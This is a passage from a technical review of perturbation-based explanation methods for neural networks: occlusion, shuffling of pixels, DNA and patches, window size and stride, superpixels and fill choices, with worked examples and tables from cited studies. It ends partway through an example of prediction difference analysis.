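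To know the correct answer, they used classifiers that first detect concepts and then add them up with known weights. They measured the correlation between these weights, adjusted for how much each concept varies, and the importance that each method assigned. For comparison they used Grad-CAM and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs on partly hidden versions of an image. The brackets contain 95% intervals:

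| Classifiers | DEPICT | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classifiers of colored shapes | 0.92 (0.90 to 0.93) | 0.73 (0.68 to 0.76) | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) |
| 15 classifiers of homes and hotels, each trained to rely on one concept | 0.73 (0.59 to 0.83) | 0.15 (−0.02 to 0.30) | −0.10 (−0.23 to 0.03) |
| 6 scene classifiers without this special training | 0.35 (−0.05 to 0.66) | 0.27 (0.01 to 0.52) | 0.15 (−0.21 to 0.50) |

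DEPICT did well when the images were simple or one concept dominated. The last row is closest to ordinary use, but its intervals are too wide to show an advantage, and the generated images were good enough for only three of those six classifiers. The comparison probably favors DEPICT somewhat, because Jabbour and colleagues had to derive rankings from the Grad-CAM and LIME maps by measuring their overlap with each object's outline. That overlap depends partly on the object's size and shape, and neither method was designed to produce such rankings.

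They also trained three pneumonia classifiers to rely on a patient's age, sex or body mass index. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Shuffling sex in the captions reduced the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. The classifier was trained to rely on sex, but the concept detector also detected changes in lung opacity and lung lesions after shuffling, which might account for part of such a drop.

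DEPICT ranks concepts for a dataset. It doesn't show where in an image the evidence is, so it complements an importance map but can't replace one.

### Shuffling inside a window

Within-window shuffling needs only one input. Consider a window of 2 × 2 pixels, with two black pixels (value 0) on the left and two white ones (value 1) on the right. There are $4!/(2!\,2!) = 6$ distinct arrangements, all equally likely. Suppose the score is the sum of the right column minus the sum of the left, which makes it a simple detector of vertical edges:

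| Arrangement after shuffling | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The original edge | 1/6 | 2 |
| The same edge with black and white reversed | 1/6 | −2 |
| A horizontal edge | 2/6 | 0 |
| A diagonal pattern | 2/6 | 0 |

Shuffling keeps the window's average at 0.5. The score averages 0 after shuffling, so the importance value is 2 − 0 = 2. One shuffle in six restores the original edge, and the measured change is then 0. This almost never happens in larger windows with many different pixel values.

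Shuffling the pixels within a window of a single flat color changes nothing, so the window's importance value is always 0. If a network uses a patch of plain blue sky as evidence for "airplane", covering the patch with gray may lower the score, but shuffling its pixels won't. Comparing the two maps is therefore useful. A window that matters under occlusion but not under within-window shuffling probably contributes through its color or brightness rather than its pattern, unless the gray fill caused the effect.

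With color images, it also matters whether a pixel's three color values move together. If they move separately, the shuffle changes the colors as well as their arrangement. For example, a red pixel and a blue pixel can become a magenta pixel and a black one.

### Shuffling DNA

A DNA sequence is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and some neighboring pairs are much rarer than others. In human DNA, for instance, C is followed by G less often than the frequencies of the two letters would suggest, so a plain shuffle would create too many CG pairs. *Dinucleotide shuffling* reorders the letters while preserving the count of every neighboring pair.

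For example, ACAGATA contains the pairs AC, CA, AG, GA, AT and TA. The sequence AGATACA contains the same six pairs in a different order, so it is a valid dinucleotide shuffle. AAAACGT has the same letters but contains AA three times, a pair that the original lacks. Of the 210 distinct ways to order these seven letters, only six preserve the pair counts.

Schreiber (2026) uses this kind of shuffle in *Tangermeme*, a software toolkit for DNA models, for *ablations*, which compare a model's predictions before and after altering a region. In one demonstration, Schreiber used ChromBPNet, a model that predicts how accessible DNA is to proteins in the cell. He generated 100 random sequences of 2,114 letters and put ATGATGTCAT, a short pattern that the model responds to, in the middle of each. He then dinucleotide-shuffled positions 1,030 to 1,075, which contain the pattern, and compared the average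 predictions before and after.

Averaging across sequences makes it easier to isolate the effect of the inserted pattern, because the surrounding DNA is random and differs between sequences. The shuffle destroys the pattern but keeps the region's counts of neighboring letter pairs, so a drop in the prediction means that letter order beyond those pairs mattered. It can't reveal an effect that depends only on the pair counts. CREME, a set of tests for how different stretches of DNA affect each other, also uses shuffled sequences.

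The names can be misleading. *TSPTFBS 2.0* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes "scrambling" windows of 10 letters, but its method replaces the letters with N, the symbol for an unknown letter, so it is a form of occlusion.

### Shuffling pixels and then images

Some methods combine two of the operations. In *A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology, Part II*, Chase, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect lightning from four kinds of images: infrared, visible light, water vapor, and a radar-based estimate of the liquid in a column of air. To measure the importance of one kind, they shuffled the pixels within each image of that kind and then shuffled the order of the images. This gives one importance value per kind of image rather than a map.

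The radar-based images mattered most for detecting lightning, and infrared mattered most for estimating the number of flashes. Chase and colleagues find both results plausible. A storm without a radar signal is unlikely to have lightning, and cold cloud tops, which show up in infrared, may indicate how much lightning there is.

Shuffling the order of the images would already break the link between each image and its storm. Shuffling the pixels as well removes all cloud shapes, so the network receives something that looks like noise. The loss could rise because the network needed information about the particular storm, or because it performs poorly on noise. Running each shuffle separately would help to distinguish these explanations. Pixel shuffling alone preserves each storm's average brightness, while image shuffling alone preserves realistic clouds but pairs them with the wrong storm.

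### Rearranging whole patches

Patch rearrangement tests whether a network needs the parts of an image to be in the right places. Researchers have used it in a dispute that began in 2019, when Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks often classify an image by texture when it combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, while people more often classify it by shape.

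In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time instead of putting two in conflict. They cut 800 photographs from 16 categories into 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 patches, shuffled them, and measured what percentage of the original accuracy remained. Twenty people took the same test, seeing each image for a fifth of a second.

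| | 3 × 3 patches | 6 × 6 patches |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 with basic training | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet50 with modern training | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP ViT, trained on images with text | 96% | 76% |
| People | 97% | 76% |

When Burgert and colleagues smoothed away texture instead, the version of ResNet50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy. They concluded that convolutional networks like ResNet50 rely mainly on local shape, the shape of an object's parts, and that better training reduces this reliance.

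But the large drop with 6 × 6 patches has more than one possible cause. Smaller patches cut through more parts of the object, so shuffling them no longer changes only the layout. They also create more artificial borders. On a 224-pixel image, a 3 × 3 grid has 896 pixels of internal border and a 6 × 6 grid has 2,240. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that these block-like artifacts may affect the networks.

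In a reply, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that rearranging patches also mixes objects with their backgrounds. They disrupted shape by smoothly warping the images instead, and they removed texture by blurring. To compare the two fairly, they estimated how much each change damaged the differences between categories:

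$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{changed}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

$J$ is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, calculated from fixed image statistics. If $J$ falls from 2 to 1, the damage is 0.5. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that they rely more on texture.

This reverses the earlier conclusion, but the matching may not be the reason. Jiang and colleagues also replaced patch rearrangement with warping, and four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from blurring in a preliminary test without matching. The damage measure also depends on the chosen image statistics, although three alternative measures gave broadly similar trends. The dispute over shape and texture therefore seems unresolved. The patch experiment does show that the basic ResNet50 performs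 much worse than people on images cut into 36 rearranged pieces.

Shuffling all the patches at once gives one accuracy figure per grid size, so none of these results is an importance map.

### How many shuffles?

A single shuffle can be unrepresentative. In the example with three feature values, one shuffle could have given an importance from 0 to 2.67, although the average is 1.33. Trying every order is rarely possible. *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* used 200 shuffles per feature, out of about $10^{14}$ possible for test sets of only about 17 data points.

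If the $B$ shuffles give importance values $d_1, \dots, d_B$ with average $\bar{d}$, two numbers describe their spread:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(d_b - \bar{d})^2} \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{B}}$$

The standard deviation $s$ measures how much individual shuffles differ, while the standard error, SE, measures how precisely the average is known. In the three-value example, the standard deviation over all six shuffles is 0.94, and the standard error would be about 0.30 with 10 random shuffles and 0.07 with 200. Error bars can show either number, so the caption needs to state which.

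The number of repeats varies widely. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) used 10 per feature for several types of model, while Jabbour and colleagues used 500 for the colored shapes and 25 for real images. One obvious reason to use fewer is to save compute. For 200 images with 196 patches each, 10 repeats require 392,000 runs of the network, ten times as many as covering each patch once.

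More shuffles reduce only the noise from shuffling and don't show how much the result would change with different test images or a newly trained network. Chase and colleagues drew 30 random samples of 250 images, so the spread in their results also includes differences between images. Cedro and Chlebus trained each network three times from different random starting points, which gives a rough idea of the variation between training runs. A useful report would state the number of shuffles, test examples and training runs, and which of them the error bars cover.

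Maps with many patches can also contain many false positives. If none of 196 patches had a real effect and each had a 5% chance of looking significant anyway, about 10 would look significant on average. Researchers who want to single out individual patches should correct for the number of tests or check the same patches on new images.

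## Window size and placement

The size of the window can decide whether an object shows up on an importance map at all. A strip of 12 cells is enough to see why. Cells 5 and 6 contain an object, the other cells contain background, and a window that is $w$ cells wide moves along the strip one cell at a time. Consider two networks that both give the uncovered strip a score of 0.8:

- In the *additive* network, each visible object cell adds 0.4 to the score.
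- In the *one-cell* network, the score is 0.8 as long as at least one object cell is visible, and 0 otherwise.

These are the importance values for narrow and wide windows (all positions outside the table have a value of 0):

| Window starts at cell | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive network, width 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Additive network, width 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
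| One-cell network, width 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-cell network, width 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The additive network's score drops whenever the window covers cell 5 or cell 6. With width 1 this happens at two positions, and each extra cell of width adds one more, so the map has non-zero values at $2 + w - 1$ positions. For an object of $o$ cells the number is $o + w - 1$, provided that none of these windows runs off the strip. Each value is the sum of the contributions inside the window:

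$$I_w(s) = \sum_{j=s}^{s+w-1} c_j$$

where $s$ is the window's first cell and $c_j$ is the contribution of cell $j$. A wider window therefore gives a blurred copy of the true contributions.

The one-cell network's score drops only if the window hides both object cells. A window of width 1 can't hide both, so its map is blank even though the score depends entirely on the object. A window of width 4 hides both cells at three positions.

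The two maps for width 4 look much alike, so a researcher who tried only that width couldn't tell which network had produced which map. The researcher could tell from the width-1 maps.

Wide windows can mislead too. Suppose cell 5 adds 0.4 to the score and cell 6 subtracts 0.4. With width 1, the map shows both contributions. With width 4, they cancel in all three windows that contain both cells, and only the windows covering cells 2–5 and 6–9 have non-zero values. If software plots each value at its window's center, the map is zero on the object and non-zero on either side of it.

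Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe the same dilemma for brain scans, between perturbations too large to be local and ones too small to cover a pattern. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* adds that small masks can amplify noise and make the estimates unstable.

### Two tennis balls

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tried different patch sizes on two images of a tennis ball on a blank background of 224 × 224 pixels. The ball is 19 pixels wide in one image and 84 in the other. They slid square patches 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels wide over both images and recorded the change in the probability of "tennis ball".

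For the small ball, the highlighted region grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. For the large ball, the maps were blank with patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels.

The growth is consistent with the formula $o + w - 1$, which for $o = 19$ allows a region up to 23 pixels wide with the smallest patch and 71 pixels wide with the largest.

The blank maps fit less well. Even a 53-pixel patch can't cover an 84-pixel ball, so a network that could recognize the ball from any visible part would produce blank maps for all five patch sizes. Bansal and colleagues report them only for the three smallest. More realistically, the probability might stay high until the patch hides enough of the ball. A 29-pixel patch hides at most 15% of the ball's area and a 41-pixel patch hides 30%, so the limit would lie between those two values.

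Softmax might also contribute to the blank maps. Bansal and colleagues list a probability of 0.998 for the tennis ball, and even a large change in the logits may barely change a probability that high. A map of the logit lead would show whether small patches really had so little effect.

### Changing the patch on real photographs

Bansal and colleagues randomly chose 1,735 ImageNet photographs that four networks all classified correctly. The networks were GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a *robust* version of each, trained to withstand tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors. With the stride fixed at 3, they compared the map for a 29-pixel patch with the maps for 5, 17, 41 and 53 pixels. They also compared a 53-pixel patch with patches one pixel smaller or larger.

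They measured the similarity of two maps with SSIM, an index that equals 1 for identical images. They also calculated localization error, or how poorly a map picks out the main object.

| Network | SSIM, 29 pixels against other sizes | SSIM, 53 pixels against 52 and 54 | Localization error, 52 to 54 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.35 ± 0.09 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.46 ± 0.12 |
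| Robust GoogLeNet | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.35 ± 0.04 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.37 ± 0.07 |

The number after ± is the average standard deviation for a single photograph. Changing the patch size by one pixel left the maps looking nearly the same, but the localization error for the two ordinary networks varied by about a quarter of its mean. One possible reason is that a localization measure uses a threshold to separate object from background, and a small change in a few values can move a whole region across that threshold. Across the five widely spaced sizes, the standard deviation was between 0.17 and 0.28.

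A method may have a stable benchmark score even if its map for a particular photograph depends heavily on the patch size, because averaging over a dataset can hide this variation.

No single size suited every photograph. For a picture filled by a white fence, even the 53-pixel patch barely changed the probability, so the map was almost blank. In an earlier figure by Ancona and colleagues, the maps focus on the main subject only when the gray patches are large. In another visual comparison, researchers tried masks of 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels on a photograph of a cat and a dog. They preferred 35 pixels as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness, but the maps' appearance doesn't show which one describes the network best.

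### Larger windows and larger values

Research on newer models shows the same trade-off. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* used windows of 8, 32 and 128 pixels on 512 × 512 radar images of floods. The values increased with window size, as expected, since a 128-pixel window covers 256 times the area of an 8-pixel one. Windows of similar size but different shape gave values in a similar range.

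The large windows also mixed the effects of different features. A large square over a narrow branch of a river covers the water and both banks, and its single value can't show how much each contributed. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025), a study of machine fault diagnosis, similarly found that in simulated signals the largest patches made the contributions of two components indistinguishable, while smaller patches still separated them.

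These differences in scale make merging maps risky. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) covers squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide around every pixel and averages the three drops. The average includes both fine and coarse effects, but the largest windows dominate it if they produce the largest drops.

Averaging also discards the comparison between sizes. For the one-cell network, averaging a blank map and a map with drops of 0.8 gives drops of 0.4. This hides the most informative result, that narrow windows had no effect. Separate maps, each with its own color scale, avoid this problem.

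Some data have a natural window size. In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) study voltage recordings from a 50 Hz power grid, sampled 3,200 times per second. Their window of 64 samples spans exactly one cycle. A quarter-cycle window filled with zeros would remove a peak at one position and a stretch near zero at another. The map could then show ripples caused by the wave itself rather than by a disturbance.

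The reasons given for a window size are often loose. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses windows of 50 samples on brain recordings and calls this a compromise between windows so large that they obscure local patterns and windows so small that they fail to disturb spread-out ones. That is sensible, but the same argument could support 30 samples or 80.

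### The same object, one cell to the left

A window of suitable size can still miss an object because of where it is placed. In the earlier example of the one-cell network, fixed tiles of width 4 would divide the strip into cells 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12.

If the object is in cells 5 and 6, the middle tile hides all of it and the score drops by 0.8. If the object is one cell to the left, in cells 4 and 5, the left and middle tiles each hide only half of it. Every tile then gets a value of 0, so the object disappears from the map, although the network and the window size are the same.

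A two-cell object can start at four places relative to tiles that are four cells wide, and a tile border splits it in one of them. In an image divided into tiles of 4 × 4 cells, a border splits a 2 × 2 object in 7 of 16 alignments, or 44%.

Overlapping windows solve this problem if the stride is small enough. A window of width $w$ hides an object of width $o$ completely at $w - o + 1$ consecutive positions. To guarantee that at least one window lands there, the stride $s$ must satisfy

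$$s \le w - o + 1$$

assuming that the windows also reach the edges of the image. For a two-cell object and a window of width 4, a stride of up to 3 is enough. For an image, the same condition applies to the object's width and height separately.

With the common stride of half the window's width, the window is guaranteed to cover an object completely at some position only if the object is no wider than about half the window. A 32-pixel window with a stride of 16 will fully cover any 17-pixel object at some position, but it may never fully cover a 30-pixel one.

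### Stride and cost

Smaller strides cost more runs. For an image of height $H$ and width $W$, a square window that stays inside the image has

$$N = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{H-w}{s} \right\rfloor + 1\right)\left(\left\lfloor \frac{W-w}{s} \right\rfloor + 1\right)$$

positions, where the brackets mean rounding down. The original image needs one more run. With a 224-pixel image, a 29-pixel window and a stride of 3, there are $66^2 = 4{,}356$ positions:

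| Stride for a 29-pixel window | Positions |
|---|---|
| 29 (no overlap) | 7² = 49 |
| 14 | 14² = 196 |
| 3 | 66² = 4,356 |
| 1 | 196² = 38,416 |

Halving the stride roughly quadruples the number of runs, or multiplies it by eight for a three-dimensional scan. Changing the window size at a fixed stride has much less effect. At a stride of 3, a 5-pixel window needs 5,476 runs and a 53-pixel window needs 3,364. Small windows require many runs mainly because people usually shrink the stride along with them.

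### Borders and enlarged maps

Pixels near the border usually lie in fewer windows than those in the middle. With the 29-pixel window and a stride of 3, a corner pixel lies in one window and a pixel in the middle lies in 81 to 100. If the map gives each pixel the average over its windows, the corner value depends on a single run.

Unequal coverage can make a symmetrical effect look lopsided. Suppose the one-cell network's object is in cells 5 and 6, and the windows have width 4 and stride 1. Cells 3 and 8 are equally far from the object, and each lies in one window that causes a drop of 0.8. But cell 3 is closer to the end of the strip, so it lies in only three windows, while cell 8 lies in four. Averaging over windows therefore gives 0.27 for cell 3 and 0.2 for cell 8.

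Sometimes the windows miss the border. In the table above, the seven non-overlapping windows span only 203 pixels, so they never cover the last 21 rows and columns. A user can add a final window flush with the edge or let the windows hang over it, but an overhanging window changes less of the image. A 65-pixel square centered on a corner pixel covers only 33 × 33 pixels of the image, about a quarter of the square's area.

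Enlarging a small grid of values to the size of the image can make the map look more detailed than it is, because interpolation fills the gaps between measurements with smooth transitions. With a stride of 16, a soft round spot 16 pixels wide may come from one run of the network.

Enlarging the map can also move its values to the wrong pixels. In a 224-pixel image, the centers of the 53-pixel windows run from pixel 27 to pixel 198 because each window stays inside the image. If software stretches the 58 × 58 grid to 224 × 224, it places the first value near pixel 2 instead of pixel 27, and a peak measured at pixel 60 appears near pixel 45. With 5-pixel windows, the same peak barely moves.

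Bansal and colleagues describe enlarging their grids to the full image size, so part of the difference they found between patch sizes may come from this shift. It is safer to place each value at the true center of its window, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* does, and to interpolate only between centers.

### Very large images

Microscope images of tissue can contain billions of pixels, which makes the trade-off between detail and computation much worse. Covering a square image 8,192 pixels wide with 8-pixel tiles takes more than a million runs of the network. If the number of runs stays fixed, the tiles must grow with the image.

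Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, tested occlusion on small networks trained to detect a checkerboard between 16 and 256 pixels wide. With about 200 runs per image, the highest-ranked pixel lay inside the checkerboard in about 47% of images 512 pixels wide but in only about 1% of images 8,192 pixels wide.

The low figure is partly due to how Danese and colleagues measured success. With about 200 runs, each tile in the largest images is almost 600 pixels wide, and all its pixels have the same value. They break such ties at random, so even if occlusion ranks the right tile highest, the chosen pixel has only about a 5% chance of landing on a 128-pixel checkerboard. The map may be roughly right but too imprecise to count as a success. On images of real tumors, the decline was less extreme, from about 55% to 29%.

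Their own method, Wavelet Find-and-Refine, searches from coarse to fine:

1. Divide the image into a 4 × 4 grid.
2. Replace one square at a time with a coarse, blocky version of its contents, and record the change in the logit.
3. Keep the squares whose change, positive or negative, is more than a quarter of the largest one.
4. Divide each of these into four smaller squares and repeat, normally down to a width of 8 pixels.

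If at most $k$ squares need dividing at each of $\ell$ levels, the search takes at most $17 + 4k\ell$ runs. An 8,192-pixel image has eight levels, so dividing two squares at each takes at most 81 runs. Ranking the rest of the image takes a further 127 runs, each with many regions hidden at once.

On the checkerboards, the pixel this method ranked highest lay inside the target at least 99.5% of the time. The method used an average of 188 to 222 runs on the largest images. On images of whole tissue slides, it used a median of 176 runs and ranked a tumor patch above a nearby patch of normal tissue about 95% of the time, compared with 63% for occlusion with large tiles.

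The search can fail if the first grid splits the evidence. For the one-cell network with its object in cells 4 and 5, hiding any single coarse tile leaves the score unchanged, so there is no reason to look inside any of them. Danese and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss duplicated or interacting evidence, and that it needs more computation when the evidence is widely spread. The method therefore works best when the evidence is concentrated in a few places and hiding any one of them noticeably changes the score.

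### Squares or segments?

Instead of a square, the window can be a *superpixel*, which is a group of neighboring pixels with similar colors. A popular algorithm called SLIC divides an image into superpixels by repeatedly assigning each pixel to the nearest center in color and position. Covering one superpixel may hide a whole ear without covering any of the wall behind it.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared a 7 × 7 grid with 49 SLIC segments. They tested more than 300 combinations of settings on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. All their masks faded out near the segment borders.

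To score a map, they covered the photograph in steps, starting with the least important pixels, and averaged the network's output for its original top class. They repeated this with the most important pixels first and subtracted the second average from the first. A good map should get a high score, because covering unimportant pixels should do little harm and covering important ones should do a lot. These are the scores, in percent, for four ways of calculating importance (PDA, LIME, SHAP and RISE):

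| | Square grid | SLIC segments |
|---|---|---|
| One value for each whole segment | 14.6–15.8 | 17.1–18.0 |
| Values blended across segment borders | 16.5–17.8 | 17.6–18.8 |

Switching from squares to segments added 2.2 to 2.9 points when each segment had a single value, and about 1 to 1.6 points when the values blended. The four methods differed by at most 1.3 points within any cell of the table. On average, the shape of the regions and the smoothing mattered more than the choice of method.

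Sampling mattered even more. Covering one segment at a time, as ordinary occlusion does, scored 13.3, while covering thousands of random combinations scored between 24.0 and 25.8. The choice of method also became important with few runs. With 50 random combinations, RISE scored 16.0 and LIME only 6.8. The test itself covers pixels with a flat color, so it favors maps that predict the effect of flat-color covering, which might differ from the effect of removing content in other ways.

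The flood study also favored segments, because they followed the outlines of rivers and lakes. That judgment came from looking at the maps. The study's numerical test of correctness used only 32-pixel squares, so it doesn't show that the segments described the network more accurately.

Documents are a clear counterexample to the idea that segments are always better. A page of text has many small areas of similar color whose borders have little to do with words or paragraphs. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) tested different regions for LIME and measured how well LIME's simple linear model reproduced the network's outputs, using $R^2$, which equals 1 for a perfect fit:

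| Regions | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Text boxes plus one region for the rest | 0.57 |
| Text boxes only | 0.56 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.51 |
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.39 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.22 |

A plain grid gave a better linear fit than either kind of superpixel, and regions based on text gave a better fit than the grid, though progressively covering the highest-ranked superpixels still made the network's confidence fall quickly. It makes sense to choose regions that match the units people want to ask about, such as words in a document or organs in a scan.

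Segments also require a choice of size. Bansal and colleagues found that LIME's average score on one accuracy test varied about 130 times as much when they changed the number of superpixels as when they changed the random seed. A segment that closely follows an object's outline can also reveal the object after it is covered, because graying out a dog leaves a dog-shaped patch.

### Which results survive a different window?

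Since no single setting is right for every image, it is better to test several and see what stays the same. For a 224-pixel photograph, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Choose the score and the fill, and keep them fixed.
2. Make maps with windows of 16, 32 and 64 pixels, each with a stride of half the window. If the smallest or largest object of interest is well outside this range, adjust the sizes.
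3. Repeat all three after shifting the grid right and down by half a stride.
4. Place every value at the true center of its window, and mark any borders that the windows missed.
5. For each map, list the regions that rank highest, for example the top 5% of the image.
6. Publish the maps separately, with the window sizes and strides, and state which regions appear in all of them.

The original grids need 934 runs and the shifted ones need 845. One more run for the uncovered photograph brings the total to 1,780, less than half the number needed for a single map with a 29-pixel window and a stride of 3.

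The regions that come and go are informative too:

| Result | Possible explanation | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|
| A region appears only with large windows | Small windows leave enough of the evidence visible, or large windows disturb the network more generally | Cover equally large areas elsewhere |
| A region appears only with small windows | Large windows combine evidence for and against the class | Inspect the signs on the small-window map |
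| A region disappears when the grid shifts | The window is barely large enough to hide the evidence | Use a smaller stride |

A report might then state that the dog's face ranked in the top 5% on all six maps, while the collar did so only with 16-pixel windows. The finding about the face would be much more convincing than one based on a single map, but it could still depend on the fill, because all six maps used the same one.

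## What the replacement content adds

An occluded photograph has lost whatever the window held, but it has also gained a square that wasn't there before, and the network responds to both changes. Write $x_{\setminus W}$ for an ideal input in which the window $W$ is simply missing, with nothing in its place. The importance value then splits into two parts:

$$I(W) = \underbrace{f(x) - f(x_{\setminus W})}_{\text{effect of the lost content}} + \underbrace{f(x_{\setminus W}) - f(\tilde{x}_W)}_{\text{effect of the fill}}$$

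Occlusion measures only the sum. Most image networks need a value for every pixel, so researchers can't run them on $x_{\setminus W}$ to find the two parts. For an imaginary photograph with a dog logit of 5.0 and a black fill, the parts might look like this:

| Window | Logit if the content were missing | Logit with a black square | Effect of the lost content | Effect of the fill | Importance value |
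|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's ear | 4.2 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Grass | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The grass ranks above the ear even though it contributes nothing, perhaps because a black square stands out more against bright grass than against dark fur. If the square itself lowered the logit by the same amount everywhere, the ranking would be right and only the values would be too high.

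Hiding the same area with different fills can isolate the effect of the fill. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) drew irregular masks over photographs of 196 types of car and filled them with flat gray or with cutouts of vegetation, smoke or rubble. They tested a network trained on unobstructed cars. Vegetation and rubble reduced its accuracy more than gray did, although they hid no more of the car. Maps of the network's attention suggest why. Attention stayed mostly on the visible parts of the car when the masks were gray, but often shifted to the masks when they contained vegetation or rubble.

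This is a good argument for plain fills over textured ones, including patches borrowed from other photographs, which also bring textures with them. It doesn't show that gray adds nothing, because the comparison has no version in which the hidden part is missing rather than filled in.

### Common fills and their assumptions

Each fill makes an assumption about what "missing" looks like to the network:

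| Fill | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black is neutral | It changes nothing where the image is already black, and it creates sharp edges elsewhere |
| Gray, or the average color of the dataset | An average color is neutral | It barely changes gray regions, and flat squares are rare in photographs |
| The window's own average color | The evidence lies in the variation inside the window | It leaves a coarse version of the picture |
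| Random noise | The network ignores input without a pattern | Speckle can itself affect the output |
| Blur | The evidence lies in fine detail | Colors and large shapes remain visible |
| Inpainting, in which a generator draws new content | The new content is neutral and realistic | The generator may redraw the object or add a new one |
| Samples that fit the surroundings | A statistical model knows what could plausibly be there | The model may be poor, and predictable content gets a low value |

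If the window is already black, filling it with black leaves the input unchanged, so the importance value is 0 for any network. This does little harm in the empty background of a brain scan. But if a network recognizes a cave by its dark entrance, a black fill will give the entrance a value of 0, while a white fill might show that it matters a lot.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues trace the popularity of black replacement pixels to the idea that inputs near zero are neutral for a simple model. In a weighted sum such as $2x_1 + 3x_2$, setting $x_1$ to 0 removes its term. But a deep network also has constant terms, and it compares neighboring pixels, so a group of zeros next to bright pixels can produce a strong response.

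Filling the window with its own average color has the opposite problem, because it removes too little. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, describe a photograph that a network labeled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. They divided it into segments and covered all but one. When they filled each covered segment with its own average color, which preserved the outlines of the dog, the probability was still 77%, compared with 9% when the covered segments were black.

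Sokol and Flach then compared eight fills on 100 ImageNet photographs: six fixed colors, a random color for each segment, and the segment's average color. The average color changed the predicted probability less than any other fill, and the gap grew as the segments became smaller, since small segments tend to be nearly uniform. The other seven fills gave results similar to one another.

They conclude that researchers should avoid the segment's average color. The dog example supports this, but the size of the change is ambiguous because a fill can cause a larger change either by removing more evidence or by adding more of its own.

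The effect of noise depends on whether it replaces the pixels or is added to them. In the maps by Butkus and colleagues, clipping turned the added noise into a partial occlusion of dark areas. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.05, but clipping moved a dark pixel from −1 to about 0, a change 20 times as large. Checking the altered pixel values before making a map can catch such problems.

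Pure noise isn't neutral either. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) cite earlier research in which a handwritten-digit classifier assigned 91% confidence to an image of random noise. Such an image is an *off-distribution input*, one unlike anything in the training data, and a classifier has no output for "none of these".

Blurring a region produces a less jarring image but preserves some of the region's information. Jain and colleagues heavily blurred whole photographs and could still roughly tell what they showed. A low importance value for a blurred region could therefore mean either that the region doesn't matter or that its blurred version is still informative.

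Inpainting can produce a much more natural picture. But according to Qiu and colleagues, a picture that looks plausible to people may still be off-distribution for the network, and generating one for every window takes a lot of time. Also, if the generator replaces a dog's ear with another ear, the score may hardly change, even if the network depends heavily on ears.

### Averaging over plausible contents

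Any single fill is just one guess about what else could have been in the window. In 2008, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed averaging the prediction over many possible contents, each weighted by how likely it is. Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues adapted this idea, *prediction difference analysis*, to image networks in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*. For class $c$ and window $W$, the average is

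$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus W}) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{\setminus W})\; p(c \mid x_{\setminus W}, v)$$

where $v$ runs over the possible contents of the window. The first factor is the probability of that content given the rest of the image, and the second is the network's prediction with that content in place. The method then compares the average with the original prediction, using the logarithm of the odds:

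$$\text{WE}_W = \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} - \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x_{\setminus W})}{1 - p(c \mid x_{\setminus W})}$$

WE stands for *weight of evidence*. A value of 1 means that the original content doubled the odds of the class.

Suppose a network gives a photograph a dog probability of 0.9 and the window contains an ear. To keep the sum short, assume that only three contents are possible:

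| Content of the window | Likelihood next to a dog's head | Likelihood in photographs generally | Dog probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Grass | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Wall | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

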